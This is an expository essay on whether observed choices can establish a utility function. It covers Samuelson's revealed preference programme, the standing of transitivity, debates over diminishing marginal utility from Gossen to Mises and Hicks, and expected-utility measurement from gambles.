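# Whether observed choices can establish a utility function

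## Choice, preference and utility: the terms and the question

In revealed preference theory, a branch of economics, economists infer what people prefer from what they choose. An economist takes a record of somebody's purchases, with the prices at the time, and looks for a ranking of goods that would account for the purchases. She expresses the ranking as a function that gives each option a number, called its utility, and uses the function to predict what the same person would buy at other prices. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about what this procedure establishes. The function might describe something in the person that produced the purchases, or it might only restate the purchases in another notation. Some of the principles behind the procedure may also be true by definition, in which case no purchase could count against them.

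### From a menu to a ranking

A menu is the set of options open to a person on one occasion. In a restaurant, it is roughly the printed menu; in a shop, it is every bundle of goods the person can afford. A choice is the option she takes.

A preference relation is one person's ranking of options, based on the comparison "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers A to B if she ranks A at least as good as B but does not rank B at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she ranks each at least as good as the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), philosophers usually count four properties as part of the meaning of these words: nobody strictly prefers A to B and also B to A, indifference runs in both directions, a person is indifferent between any option and itself, and strict preference excludes indifference.

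Economists normally add two further properties, which are more contentious. A ranking is complete if the person can compare any two options. Many people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, and they may not have a hidden ranking of the two. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. The standard problem case is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Somebody who likes her coffee unsweetened cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If her ranking were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she clearly prefers the first.

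### Two sets of numbers for three fruits

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a higher number goes with a more preferred option and equal numbers go with indifference. Take someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry. Here are two utility functions for her, *u* and *v*:

| | apple | banana | cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| *v* | 10 | 2 | 1 |

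Both put the fruits in the right order, and so would endlessly many others. With finitely many options, any complete and transitive ranking has a utility function. One such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself, so the fruits get 3, 2 and 1. With infinitely many options, the ranking must meet a further condition, such as continuity. A ranking that runs in a circle has no utility function, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's.

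In *u*, the step from cherry to banana is eight times as large as the step from banana to apple, and in *v* the ratio is reversed. If utility is ordinal, this difference has no meaning, because only the order of the numbers matters and any change that preserves it is allowed. If utility is cardinal, the relative size of the gaps matters too, and the only allowed changes replace *u* by *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For example, doubling *u* and adding 5 gives 25, 23 and 7, where the gaps are 2 and 16, still one to eight. No such change turns *u* into *v*, so if utility is cardinal, at most one of them is right about this person. Her choices among the three fruits cannot settle which, since both functions predict the same choice from every menu.

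### Samuelson's aim in 1938

The economists who brought utility into the theory of demand treated it as a cardinal quantity. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, divides the history into three stages. In the first, which began in the 1870s with William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger, utility was a quantity of felt pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure such a quantity and that economists should confine themselves to how consumers rank their options. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on that basis. They drew indifference curves, each joining bundles that a consumer likes equally well, and made assumptions about their shape.

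Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought the ordinalists had only partly removed utility from their analysis. Even the most modern analysis, he wrote, "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". The ordinalists refused to claim knowledge of utility by introspection, but introspection gives no better knowledge of the shape of an indifference curve. They assumed, for instance, that a person who keeps trading away one good for another will ask for more and more of the second good for each further unit of the first. Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe this, other than that it leads to plausible-looking demand functions. The reasoning was either circular or based on evidence that many economists no longer accepted.

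Samuelson proposed to start from choices instead. His central condition was roughly that if a person takes A when she could have had B, she takes B only when she can't have A. Someone who buys A on Monday when she could afford B, and B on Tuesday when she could afford A, has broken this rule. An observer can establish that from prices and receipts without assuming anything about her mind. Wong, who wrote a book on Samuelson's programme, quotes another 1938 paper in which Samuelson claimed, slightly prematurely, that his new postulates led to a theory containing all the elements of the old one. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts that Samuelson could not derive everything ordinal utility theory implied about demand, and that Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 by adding further restrictions on choice.

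Houthakker showed that the theory without utility and the theory with ordinal utility had the same implications for demand, so whenever a consumer obeyed the restrictions, there was a utility function that would generate her demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. The programme was meant to remove utility from economics, but it gave economists a method for making utility functions. Beck cites Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's description of current practice, in which economists take the choices people made from some menus, pick a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, fit the parameters to those choices, and use the fitted function to predict choices from the remaining menus.

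Samuelson may never have wanted to discard utility, despite the usual account. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, examined the papers Samuelson wrote at Harvard between 1936 and 1940 and concluded that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. On this reading, the hostile remarks quoted above belong to a short period of experiment, and later historians have no great reversal to explain.

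### Three theories under one name

People who argue about "revealed preference theory" often mean different things by the term, and Beck separates three. The first is the research programme just described, with its theorems and its methods for deriving utility functions from choices. The second is the claim that economists should count only choices as evidence, and leave aside self-reports and the findings of psychologists and neuroscientists. The third is a claim about what preferences are. It holds that to say someone prefers X to Y is just to say that she would choose X in certain circumstances where Y was available.

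The claim about what preferences are is a version of analytic behaviourism, the doctrine that talk of a mental state is talk of how someone would behave. The logical positivists, who wanted to tie every meaningful statement to some test, treated physical quantities similarly. For them, to say that a liquid has a certain temperature is to say that the mercury in a thermometer dipped into it would rise to a certain mark. The claim about preferences, called the behavioural view, is narrower than behaviourism in general because it concerns only economics. In Beck's example, an economist who holds this view can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean a state of her own mind, as long as she uses the word at work only for a pattern in choices. The rival mental-state view is that a preference is a state of mind which, together with beliefs, causes choices.

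One can accept the research programme without either of the other claims. An economist may run Afriat's construction on a year of grocery receipts while believing that preferences are states of the shopper's mind and that a questionnaire would have told her more about them. The behavioural view supports the restriction on evidence, because if a preference is only a pattern in choices, there is nothing further for a questionnaire to measure. Sources disagree about how many economists hold the behavioural view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that economists have largely declined to follow Samuelson and that a psychological reading of preference now dominates. Beck, who argues against the behavioural view, thinks that many economists still endorse it. Some of this disagreement may arise because economists can use the methods for a whole career without having to decide between the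 two views.

### Definitions, consequences, hypotheses and conveniences

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true in virtue of the meanings of its words. Anyone who understands English can check that "ophthalmologists are doctors" is true, whereas "ophthalmologists are rich" is empirical and checking it requires a survey of incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives this example and describes a test, going back to the logician Gottlob Frege, which consists of replacing the defined word with its definition and seeing whether a truth of logic results. Replacing "ophthalmologists" with "doctors who specialise in eyes" gives "doctors who specialise in eyes are doctors", which is true whatever one puts in place of "doctors" and "eyes". The same replacement does not turn "ophthalmologists are rich" into a truth of logic.

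An empirical claim is falsifiable if at least one possible set of observations would contradict it, even if nobody can carry out the test in practice. To learn every option that a person finds acceptable on a menu, an observer would have to watch her choose from that menu repeatedly. *Is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, raises the question of how many observations would be enough. According to a leading textbook, bread today and bread tomorrow are, strictly, different commodities, and on that definition the observer could never see her face the same menu twice.

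Some philosophers reject any fundamental division between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, called belief in such a division an ill-founded dogma. His doubt has the least force where a writer has stipulated a term's meaning, as economists have with "revealed preferred". It has more force with "prefer", which people used long before economists adopted it, and some arguments over preference are hard to settle for that reason.

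In the theory of choice, it helps to distinguish four kinds of principle. The first is a definition, such as the rule that a chosen option is revealed preferred to everything else on the menu. The second is a logical consequence of definitions. Some consequences are easy to prove. For example, if nobody strictly prefers A to B and also B to A, it follows that nobody strictly prefers a thing to itself. Others, such as Afriat's theorem, are much harder. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem this way: a dataset can be treated as the choices of a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of revealed preference with a strict step in it, a condition known as GARP. Purchase data can't show whether the theorem is true, but they can be used to test whether a particular household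 satisfies GARP. The claim that it does is the third kind of principle, an empirical hypothesis, which a single such cycle would refute.

The remaining standing is that of a modelling assumption, which economists may know to be false but keep because it makes a theory tractable. Jevons assumed that the utility a person gets from one good does not depend on how much she has of any other, which can hardly be true of bread and butter. Moscati (2005) explains in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* that once Francis Edgeworth allowed goods to interact, in 1881, the theory no longer guaranteed that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Over the century he studied, Moscati found that consumer theorists accepted more realistic assumptions only where these did not weaken the theory's power to derive exact results. Pointing out that such an assumption is false therefore does little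 to dislodge it, because its users already knew that.

Writers differ on whether the transitivity of preference is a hypothesis, an assumption or something close to a definition. A psychologist who offers people cups of coffee treats it as a rather shaky hypothesis. An economist who wants a utility function assumes it, because no utility function can represent a cyclic ranking. The philosopher Donald Davidson treated it as close to a definition. He asked what it would mean to measure length by a number if "longer than" were not transitive. He thought we have to interpret "longer than" so that transitivity holds, and "prefers" in the same way. On his view, an apparent cycle is a sign that the observer has misread the person.

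Still others defend transitivity as a norm of rationality, using the money pump argument. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap that she thinks is an improvement. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays to exchange C for B, and pays to exchange B for A. She now has A again and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that each swap is always worth some money to her, however much she has already paid. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that she ought not to have such preferences, so people who do have them are not evidence against the norm.

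### Existence and uniqueness

Whether observed choices can establish a utility function depends on whether any utility function fits the choices and, if so, whether only one does. A function fits, or rationalises, a set of choices if every option the person took has at least as much utility as anything else on its menu. The question of whether only one function fits is about identification. Economists say that data identify a quantity when the data determine it uniquely, given the assumptions. Crawford and De Rock (2013) describe applied work as first checking whether the data are consistent with utility maximisation and, if they are, recovering as much of the function as possible.

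A person's choices may fit no utility function except a constant one. Suppose someone chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. The only functions that fit these choices give all three fruits the same number, and such a function fits any choices, because under it no option is worse than another. So whether a utility function fits someone's choices is a meaningful question only if something rules out indifference between all options. In consumer data, requiring utility to increase with the quantities of goods rules it out.

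Uniqueness can fail in two ways. First, the observed choices may leave the ranking incomplete. Suppose an observer has seen only that the person takes the apple over the banana and the apple over the cherry. The functions *u* and *v* fit these choices, but so does a function that gives 10 to the apple, 1 to the banana and 5 to the cherry. When the apples have run out, this third function predicts that she will take the cherry, while *u* and *v* predict the banana, so an economist who picked the wrong one would make a wrong prediction. If she is then seen taking the banana over the cherry, the third function is ruled out and the ranking is complete. Second, functions that give the same ranking can still differ in the gaps between their values. *u* and *v* have opposite gaps, but both fit all her choices, and no further choice among apples, bananas and cherries can show which is correct.

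## Diminishing marginal utility: psychological law, logical truth or feature of the scale

The marginal utility of a good is the utility a person gets from one more unit of it, given what she already has. Diminishing marginal utility is the claim that each further unit adds less than the one before. If a first loaf of bread raises her utility from 0 to 10 and a second raises it from 10 to 18, the additions are 10 and 8, so her marginal utility for bread is falling. The claim compares the gaps between utility numbers, and choices among an apple, a banana and a cherry could not establish the sizes of those gaps. Economists nevertheless counted it among their firmest laws for decades. Some thought they had found it in human psychology, and others thought they could prove it without observing anybody. In the 1930s the ordinalists concluded that it was only a feature of the numbers an economist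 happened to choose.

### Satiation and the law of sensation

Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a retired Prussian official, stated the psychological version in an 1854 book that hardly anyone read until Jevons championed it in the 1870s. Barta (2021), in *Beyond Diminishing Marginal Utility*, quotes Jevons's summary that a person who keeps consuming one thing gets less and less pleasure from it "up to the point of satiety". Gossen's practical rule was to spend so that the last bit of each good brings equal pleasure. Suppose that coffees and rolls cost a euro each, and that successive coffees would give someone 10, 7, 4 and 1 units of pleasure, and successive rolls 8, 4 and 2. With five euros, she does best to buy three coffees and two rolls, and the last of each gives her 4 units.

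In the passage that *Robinson on Marshall on Diminishing Marginal Utility* (2014) reprints, Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the following generation, adds the condition that the person's tastes have no time to change. A listener who enjoys music more the more of it she hears is therefore no exception to the law, and neither is a miser or a drunkard. The condition rules out much of the apparent evidence against the law, since anyone whose appetite grows may have changed in the meantime. But a diner who got more pleasure from the second spoonful of soup than from the first, five seconds earlier, would still count against it.

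Zafirovski (2026) recalls in *Statement of the Obvious, Revolutionary Discovery. or Both?* that Marshall also thought the law "too obvious" to need stating. Zafirovski argues that its proponents contradicted themselves by presenting a self-evident principle as a revolutionary discovery. But a statement can be obvious from experience without being true by definition, as with the fact that eating makes people full.

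Barta offers an empirical counterexample in which a castaway must climb a palm and crack a shell before he can enjoy a coconut, so his utility falls before it rises. But the fall comes from the work of getting food, whereas Gossen's law concerns consuming it, and Barta concedes that the example breaks Gossen's restriction to the same kind of consumption. If utility is pleasure, the most direct evidence about the law would be evidence of pleasure, such as what people report while they eat. A receipt for three coffees and two rolls is consistent with many sets of numbers besides those above.

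Some economists hoped for firmer support from experimental psychology. The physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that the smallest difference in weight people can notice is roughly a fixed proportion of the weight they are already holding. Gustav Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Each doubling of the stimulus then adds the same amount of sensation, so equal increases add less and less, which looks very much like Gossen's law. The German economist Lujo Brentano connected the theory of value to this result, and in 1908 the sociologist Max Weber attacked the connection in a review of Brentano's book.

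*Max Weber on the Methodological Foundations of Economic Theory* (Csontos, 1998) reconstructs Weber's argument against treating marginal utility theory as a special case of psychophysics. Weber argued that a shared history doesn't make one theory a special case of another, just as Darwin's theory is not Malthus's even though Darwin learned from him. He also didn't believe that one logarithmic curve could describe the satisfaction people get from Tiffany vases, toilet paper, sausage, editions of the classics and the services of priests. Such a curve doesn't help us understand someone who goes hungry to buy books. His main objection was that the two sciences work in opposite directions, since psychophysics studies how external stimuli produce states of mind and economics studies how needs produce actions.

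Weber's list of goods is a stronger objection to a logarithmic utility curve than to satiation, since one can reject any common curve for vases and priests and still think that a second unit of either is less useful than the first. But he didn't need to refute Gossen, because he held that marginal utility theory rests on the categories of ends and means. He also held that it treats people as if they ran their lives by commercial bookkeeping. He knew that real people seldom do this, and kept the theory as an idealisation useful for analysis. Not everybody accepted this separation of the theory from psychophysics. Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, used E. H. Weber's and Fechner's laws to derive hypotheses about people's attitudes to risk.

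### Mises's argument from ranked ends

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, in *Human Action* (1949), also started from ends and means, but he tried to prove the law from them. He said that his argument was independent of Gossen's claim about satiation. In a passage that Barta quotes, he wrote: "Our statement is formal and aprioristic and does not depend on any experience." His American follower Murray Rothbard spelled out the steps in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, published by the Mises Institute. They come to this:

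1. People act, which means that they use scarce means to reach ends.
2. A person ranks her ends and serves a higher-ranked end before a lower one.
3. She has *n* interchangeable units of some good.
4. Each unit can serve one end by itself.
5. So *n* units serve her *n* highest ends, and if she loses a unit she gives up the *n*th. The more units she has, the lower that end stands in her ranking.

Rothbard gives the example of a man with six horses. One pulls a wagon, and another, Seabiscuit, is used for the least important job, pleasure riding. If the wagon horse dies, the man moves Seabiscuit to the wagon and stops riding for pleasure. Whichever horse he loses, he gives up the sixth-ranked end. If he had only four horses, losing one would make him give up the fourth-ranked end, which matters more to him.

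The argument explains why people usually want an ounce of platinum more than a loaf of bread, although bread in general is far more useful. A person with plenty of bread chooses between one more loaf, which would serve some minor end, and one ounce of platinum, not between bread in general and platinum in general. The argument also doesn't depend on the size of the differences between utility numbers. For the Austrians, as the Mises Institute explains, marginal utility is the utility of the marginal unit, not an addition to some total, and it has a rank but no size.

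The conclusion follows from the five steps, so any weakness must lie in the premises. Premise 3 is awkward for Austrians, who hold that choosing something shows a strict preference for it. A man who regards his horses as interchangeable is indifferent between them, and no choice of his could show that. Robert Nozick argued in 1977 that the law nevertheless requires indifference. Premise 4 is a bigger problem. Rothbard assumes it "for simplicity", but the proof fails without it, and it doesn't follow from the fact that people act.

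### Four eggs and one cake

Suppose a cook needs four eggs for a cake. With fewer, she can only boil them, and she would much rather have the cake. The second and third eggs each go to a less urgent use than the one before, but the fourth makes the cake possible and seems to be worth more than the third. An observer could see this in her trades. With two oranges and two eggs, she refuses to give up an orange for a third egg, but with two oranges and three eggs, she gives up an orange for a fourth.

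Rothbard replied that the case mistakes what the good is. Units of one good must be "equally serviceable", and the fourth egg can do something that the first could not. The eggs are therefore not units of a single supply, and the law applies only to sets of four. Rothbard treats money the same way. If a car costs 60 ounces of gold, the sixtieth ounce seems worth much more than the fifty-ninth, but he says that the unit for this purchase is 60 ounces. If prices change and a fifth unit of money becomes more valuable than the fourth was, he concludes that the units were not homogeneous.

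The economist David Friedman's *Critique of a Version of Austrian Economics* makes the same objection with car tyres, where the fourth is worth more than the third. It then applies Rothbard's test to the cases the law was supposed to cover. A second glass of water is not as serviceable as the first, because the first has quenched the drinker's thirst. Having earlier units changes what later ones are good for. This usually makes the later units less valuable, but with eggs and tyres it makes one of them more valuable.

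Friedman's point leaves Rothbard with a dilemma, because "equally serviceable" could mean two things. It could mean that it makes no difference which unit the person uses for which job. Rothbard's horses then qualify, but so do the eggs, since any of the four could be the last to arrive, so the eggs are a counterexample. Or it could mean that each unit adds the same service to what the person already has. In that case the eggs don't qualify, but neither do the horses or any other good whose marginal utility diminishes.

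Counting in fours is legitimate in itself. Someone who says beforehand that bakers count eggs in fours predicts that the second set of four will matter less than the first. A Mises Institute article describes this pattern, with the first set used for a cake and the second for scrambled eggs. But such a prediction can be false. Friedman imagines a video game that takes two hours and is frustrating to leave halfway, so the second hour of leisure is worth more than the first. Rothbard could make the unit two hours, but Friedman answers that the game might be more fun the second time.

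If the defender of the law now says that the unit must have been four hours, he is choosing the unit by looking at the valuations that the law was meant to constrain. The law then becomes irrefutable. Some choice of unit will fit any valuations, because the whole stock can always serve as the unit, which leaves no second unit to compare with the first. Rothbard himself says that when a stock has to be treated as a whole, it counts as one unit and the law still applies.

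This defence protects the law but limits what it can predict. A law about sets of four eggs doesn't predict what a cook with three eggs will offer her neighbour for one more. Mises's proof does establish, as a logical truth, that if each unit can serve a separate end and the ends matter independently of one another, then further units serve lower-ranked ends. Whether horses, eggs or hours of leisure meet these conditions for a particular person is a matter of fact.

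### Three functions, one set of choices

In 1934 Hicks and Allen, unlike Mises, removed marginal utility from the theory of demand. A small example shows why. Suppose a person has *x* loaves of bread and *y* pieces of cheese, both greater than zero, and consider three utility functions: *xy*, *x*²*y*² and ln *x* + ln *y*. The second is the square of the first, and the third is the logarithm of the first. Squaring positive numbers or taking their logarithms never changes their order, so all three functions rank every pair of bundles the same way. If bread costs 2 euros, cheese costs 3 euros and she has 12 euros to spend, each function predicts that she will buy three loaves and two pieces of cheese.

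Now hold her cheese at two pieces and give her more bread:

| Loaves | *xy* | *x*²*y*² | ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | 2.08 |

In the *xy* column each further loaf adds 2, so marginal utility is constant. In the next column the additions are 12, 20 and 28, so marginal utility increases. In the last they are 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29, so it diminishes. No choice between bundles of bread and cheese could be evidence for one column over another, because all three functions rank the bundles in the same order.

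The example isn't a special case. Take any smooth utility function *u* that rises with the amount of bread, and replace it with *f*(*u*), where *f* is some increasing function. Whether marginal utility rises or falls depends on the second derivative with respect to bread, which is now

*f*′(*u*)·*u*ₓₓ + *f*″(*u*)·(*u*ₓ)²

Here *u*ₓ is the marginal utility of bread under the old function and *u*ₓₓ is the rate at which it changes. The person's tastes fix the ranking, but the economist picks *f*. He can make marginal utility increase at any given point by choosing an *f* that bends upwards sharply enough for the second term to outweigh the first, or make it diminish by choosing one that bends downwards sharply enough. So if utility is ordinal, diminishing marginal utility is neither true nor false of anybody.

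In 1934, Oskar Lange tried to save diminishing marginal utility by supposing that people can rank changes as well as bundles. Someone might judge, for example, that going from one loaf to two is a bigger improvement than going from two to three. If they make such judgements consistently, they have a utility function whose differences show which changes they consider bigger. Samuelson replied in 1938 that a ranking of changes yields cardinal utility only under the further assumption that the changes add up properly. Ordinary choices between bundles also don't show how anyone ranks changes. Gerasimou notes that the idea of people ranking differences in the intensity of their preferences has nonetheless persisted, often implicitly, in welfare economics, voting theory and elsewhere.

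The ordinalist argument proves that choices between bundles leave marginal utility undetermined. To conclude that talk of marginal utility is meaningless, one must also assume that a concept has meaning only so far as choices can reveal it. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) criticizes Samuelson's positivist standard of meaning for leaving economists without an accepted language for any richer information about utility. Someone who rejects that standard can accept every line of the bread table and still hold that bread gives less pleasure as one eats more of it, but must support the claim with something other than those choices.

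### The rate at which people exchange one good for another

Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that a person could give up for a little more of another and be neither better nor worse off. For small changes, it equals the ratio of the two marginal utilities. If the utility of *x* units of bread and *y* units of cheese is *xy*, the marginal utilities are *y* and *x*, and their ratio is *y*/*x*. With *x*²*y*² the marginal utilities are 2*xy*² and 2*x*²*y*, and with ln *x* + ln *y* they are 1/*x* and 1/*y*. The ratio is *y*/*x* in both cases too, because changing the scale multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio.

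The rate diminishes if a person gives up less cheese for each additional loaf of bread while staying equally well off. Under all three functions, she is indifferent between two loaves with six pieces of cheese, three loaves with four pieces, and four loaves with three. So she would give up two pieces for the third loaf and only one for the fourth.

Not everybody has such preferences. Someone might prefer either four glasses of beer or four glasses of milk in an evening to two of each, and she shows this by never choosing the mixture when all three are on the menu. Assuming that the marginal rate of substitution diminishes therefore rules out some possible choices. But purchases from ordinary budgets are poor evidence of a violation, because if any increasing utility function fits them, Afriat's construction gives a concave one that also fits.

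Diminishing marginal utility and a diminishing rate of substitution have similar names, and textbooks often treat them as one principle. Dittmer (2005), in *Diminishing marginal utility in economics textbooks*, found that many introductory books derive the law of demand, by which people buy less of a good when its price rises, from diminishing marginal utility. More advanced books derive it from ordinal preferences and a diminishing rate of substitution. According to Dittmer, one derivation cannot replace the other, because diminishing marginal utility for all goods is neither necessary nor sufficient for a diminishing rate of substitution.

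Diminishing marginal utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a diminishing rate of substitution. It isn't necessary because the function *x*²*y*² has increasing marginal utility for both goods and still has a diminishing rate of substitution. To see that it isn't sufficient, suppose the first glass of beer or milk adds 10, a second glass of the same adds 8, and a glass of the other kind adds 6, since the two don't go well together. Two beers then give 18, two milks give 18 and one of each gives 16. Each further glass of beer adds less than the last, yet one glass of each is worse than two of either.

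In this case the goods interact. Jevons assumed that goods never do, and under that assumption diminishing marginal utility for every good implies a diminishing rate of substitution. Introductory textbooks that infer the second from the first need a similar assumption, stated or not.

### How much measurement the law needs

A fully cardinal scale would give the law a meaning, since its permitted changes never turn shrinking gaps in utility into growing ones. But a weaker scale is enough. Mandler (2006), in *Cardinality versus Ordinality*, compares assumptions about utility by how much measurement they require. He starts from the set of all functions that count as equally good descriptions of a person, rather than from a single function. This set is very large under ordinal utility and small under cardinal utility.

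Requiring concavity restricts utility functions more than order alone does, but less than a cardinal scale does. A utility function is concave if the utility of any mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. For a single good, this means that marginal utility never rises. Suppose the admissible functions for bread are all increasing, concave functions. One may give 10, 18, 24 and 28 to one, two, three and four loaves, and another may give 10, 15, 17 and 18. Marginal utility falls in both, but proportionally faster in the second, a difference that cannot arise between functions in a cardinal set. A function that gives 10, 30, 60 and 100 has the same order but is not admissible, because its marginal utility rises.

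An earlier version, Mandler's *Compromises Between Cardinality and Ordinality in Preference Theory and Social Choice* (2001), showed that diminishing marginal utility is also enough to justify utilitarian recommendations on redistribution, for which economists usually assume full cardinality. The 2006 paper adds that Kenneth Arrow and Tjalling Koopmans's well-known explanation of why people like mixtures relies on cardinal utilities, although economists had taken it for an ordinal theory. Mandler's classification shows how strong an assumption diminishing marginal utility is, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. Choices between bundles of bread and cheese still can't exclude the function with increasing marginal utility.

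### What additivity adds

Economists get such evidence by assuming more about the form of the utility function. Some use choices between gambles, which raise difficulties of their own. Others assume additive separability, which means that the utility of a bundle is a sum with one term for each good, such as *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*). This is Jevons's assumption, now used as a restriction on rankings. If a ranking has an additive utility function, and certain technical conditions hold, then its only other additive functions come from multiplying that one by a positive number and adding a constant. The relative sizes of utility differences are therefore the same in all of them.

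The bread and cheese ranking shows how choices fix them. We can use the step from one piece of cheese to two as the unit of utility. The person is indifferent between two loaves with one piece of cheese and one loaf with two pieces, so if utility is additive, going from one loaf to two adds one unit. She is also indifferent between four loaves with one piece and two loaves with two, so going from two loaves to four adds another unit, and going from four to eight adds a third. She needs one more loaf for the first unit, two for the second and four for the third, so bread has diminishing marginal utility for her. Of the three functions in the table, only ln *x* + ln *y* is a sum, and it is the one in which marginal utility falls.

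The ranking is the same as before, and *xy* still represents it. Her choices show that her ranking has an additive representation, but they don't show that utility really is a sum and not a product. An economist may stipulate the additive scale, and then "bread has diminishing marginal utility" is shorthand for the sequence one, two, four. If he instead believes that bread and cheese produce separate satisfactions which add up in the person's mind, he is making a psychological claim and needs evidence for it beyond her choices.

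Choices can show that a ranking has no additive representation. With three or more goods, an additive representation requires that the rate at which a person exchanges any two never depends on how much she has of the others. Someone who will give up less bread for butter when she has jam violates this condition. Additivity across periods requires that yesterday's dinner make no difference to how she exchanges today's dinner for tomorrow's. People who get tired of curry violate this, as does Marshall's music lover, who values later concerts more because of the earlier ones.

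Where utility does add up across periods, spending patterns can be evidence about marginal utility. Friedman considers a person who doesn't care whether a given pleasure comes this year or next. If the marginal utility of spending diminishes, she divides her money evenly between the two years. If it increased, she would do better to spend everything in one of them. On these assumptions, an even split is evidence of diminishing marginal utility, provided that her tastes stay the same.

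The cook's two choices refute a similar combination of assumptions: stable tastes, additive utility over eggs and oranges, and diminishing marginal utility for eggs. She kept her orange when offered a third egg but gave it up for a fourth. If her tastes are stable and her utility is additive, an orange is worth the same to her however many eggs she has. The third egg therefore adds less utility than an orange and the fourth adds more, so her marginal utility for eggs has increased.

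They haven't refuted diminishing marginal utility by itself. Here is a utility function that fits both trades and keeps it:

| | 2 eggs | 3 eggs | 4 eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 orange | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| 2 oranges | 21 | 25 | 28 |

She keeps the orange in the first trade because 21 is more than 20, and gives it up in the second because 26 is more than 25. In each row the fourth egg adds less than the third. This is possible because the function is not additive. The second orange adds 11 to her utility when she has two eggs, 5 when she has three and 2 when she has four. An observer could test additivity separately by offering her apples for oranges, first when she has two eggs and then when she has four. If the number of apples she demands changes with the number of eggs, her utility is not additive, and her two trades are no longer evidence against diminishing marginal utility.

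## Utility measured from gambles: whether it explains risk aversion

Choices between bundles of bread and cheese don't establish the sizes of utility differences, but choices between gambles might. A person who gives up a sure $40 for a chance at $100 shows something about how much more she values the $100. *Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) traces this approach to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a new form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and some economists hoped that utility could again be treated as cardinal, this time based on choices alone.

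### Four axioms and a scale

A gamble is a list of prizes with a probability for each, and a sure prize counts as a gamble with probability one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns a person whose ranking of gambles satisfies four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, here applied to gambles. The other two are:

- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
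- Independence: she prefers A to B if and only if she prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities, whatever C is.

Continuity rules out preferring two dollars to one while refusing any risk of death, however tiny, for the extra dollar. Independence is based on the idea that if two gambles offer the same chance of C, that chance shouldn't affect the choice between them, because a person who gets C gets the same thing whichever gamble she took.

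By the theorem, a ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms if and only if it orders them by their expected utility under some function *u*. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances, like those of a fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that many theorists instead interpret them as a person's degrees of belief. An observer then has to infer the person's beliefs as well as her utilities.

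An experimenter can measure someone's utility for money by setting *u*($0) = 0 and *u*($100) = 1. He offers her a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and varies the sum until she is indifferent. If this happens at $40, then *u*($40) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. He then repeats the procedure on each half of the scale. If she is indifferent between $17 and an even chance of $40 or nothing, *u*($17) = 0.25, and if she is indifferent between $66 and an even chance of $100 or $40, *u*($66) = 0.75. Raising her utility from 0 to 0.25 therefore takes $17, and the next three increases of 0.25 take $23, $26 and $34. Because each increase takes more money than the last, her utility curve is concave, which means that her marginal utility for money diminishes.

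From these answers we can predict how she will value a gamble she hasn't seen, an even chance of $17 or $66. To her, $17 is as good as a 25% chance of $100, and $66 is as good as a 75% chance. By independence, replacing each prize with its equivalent makes no difference to her. This gives a 50% chance of $100, which she values at $40, so she should value the new gamble at $40 too. If she would rather have $38 than the new gamble, she has broken one of the axioms.

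The scale is cardinal because a change that preserves only the order of its numbers can make it predict the wrong choices involving gambles. Squaring *u* leaves sure sums in the same order, but it gives $40 a value of 0.25 and the even chance of $100 an expected value of 0.5. The squared scale therefore predicts that she will prefer the gamble, but she is indifferent.

As with the additive scale for bread and cheese, this depends on requiring a particular form. Suppose we number each gamble by the sure sum she finds equally good. The even chance of $100 gets 40, a sure $40 gets 40 and a sure $100 gets 100. These numbers rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does, yet each further dollar adds the same amount. However, a gamble's number is not always the average of its prizes' numbers, which for the even chance of $100 would be 50. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had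 practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

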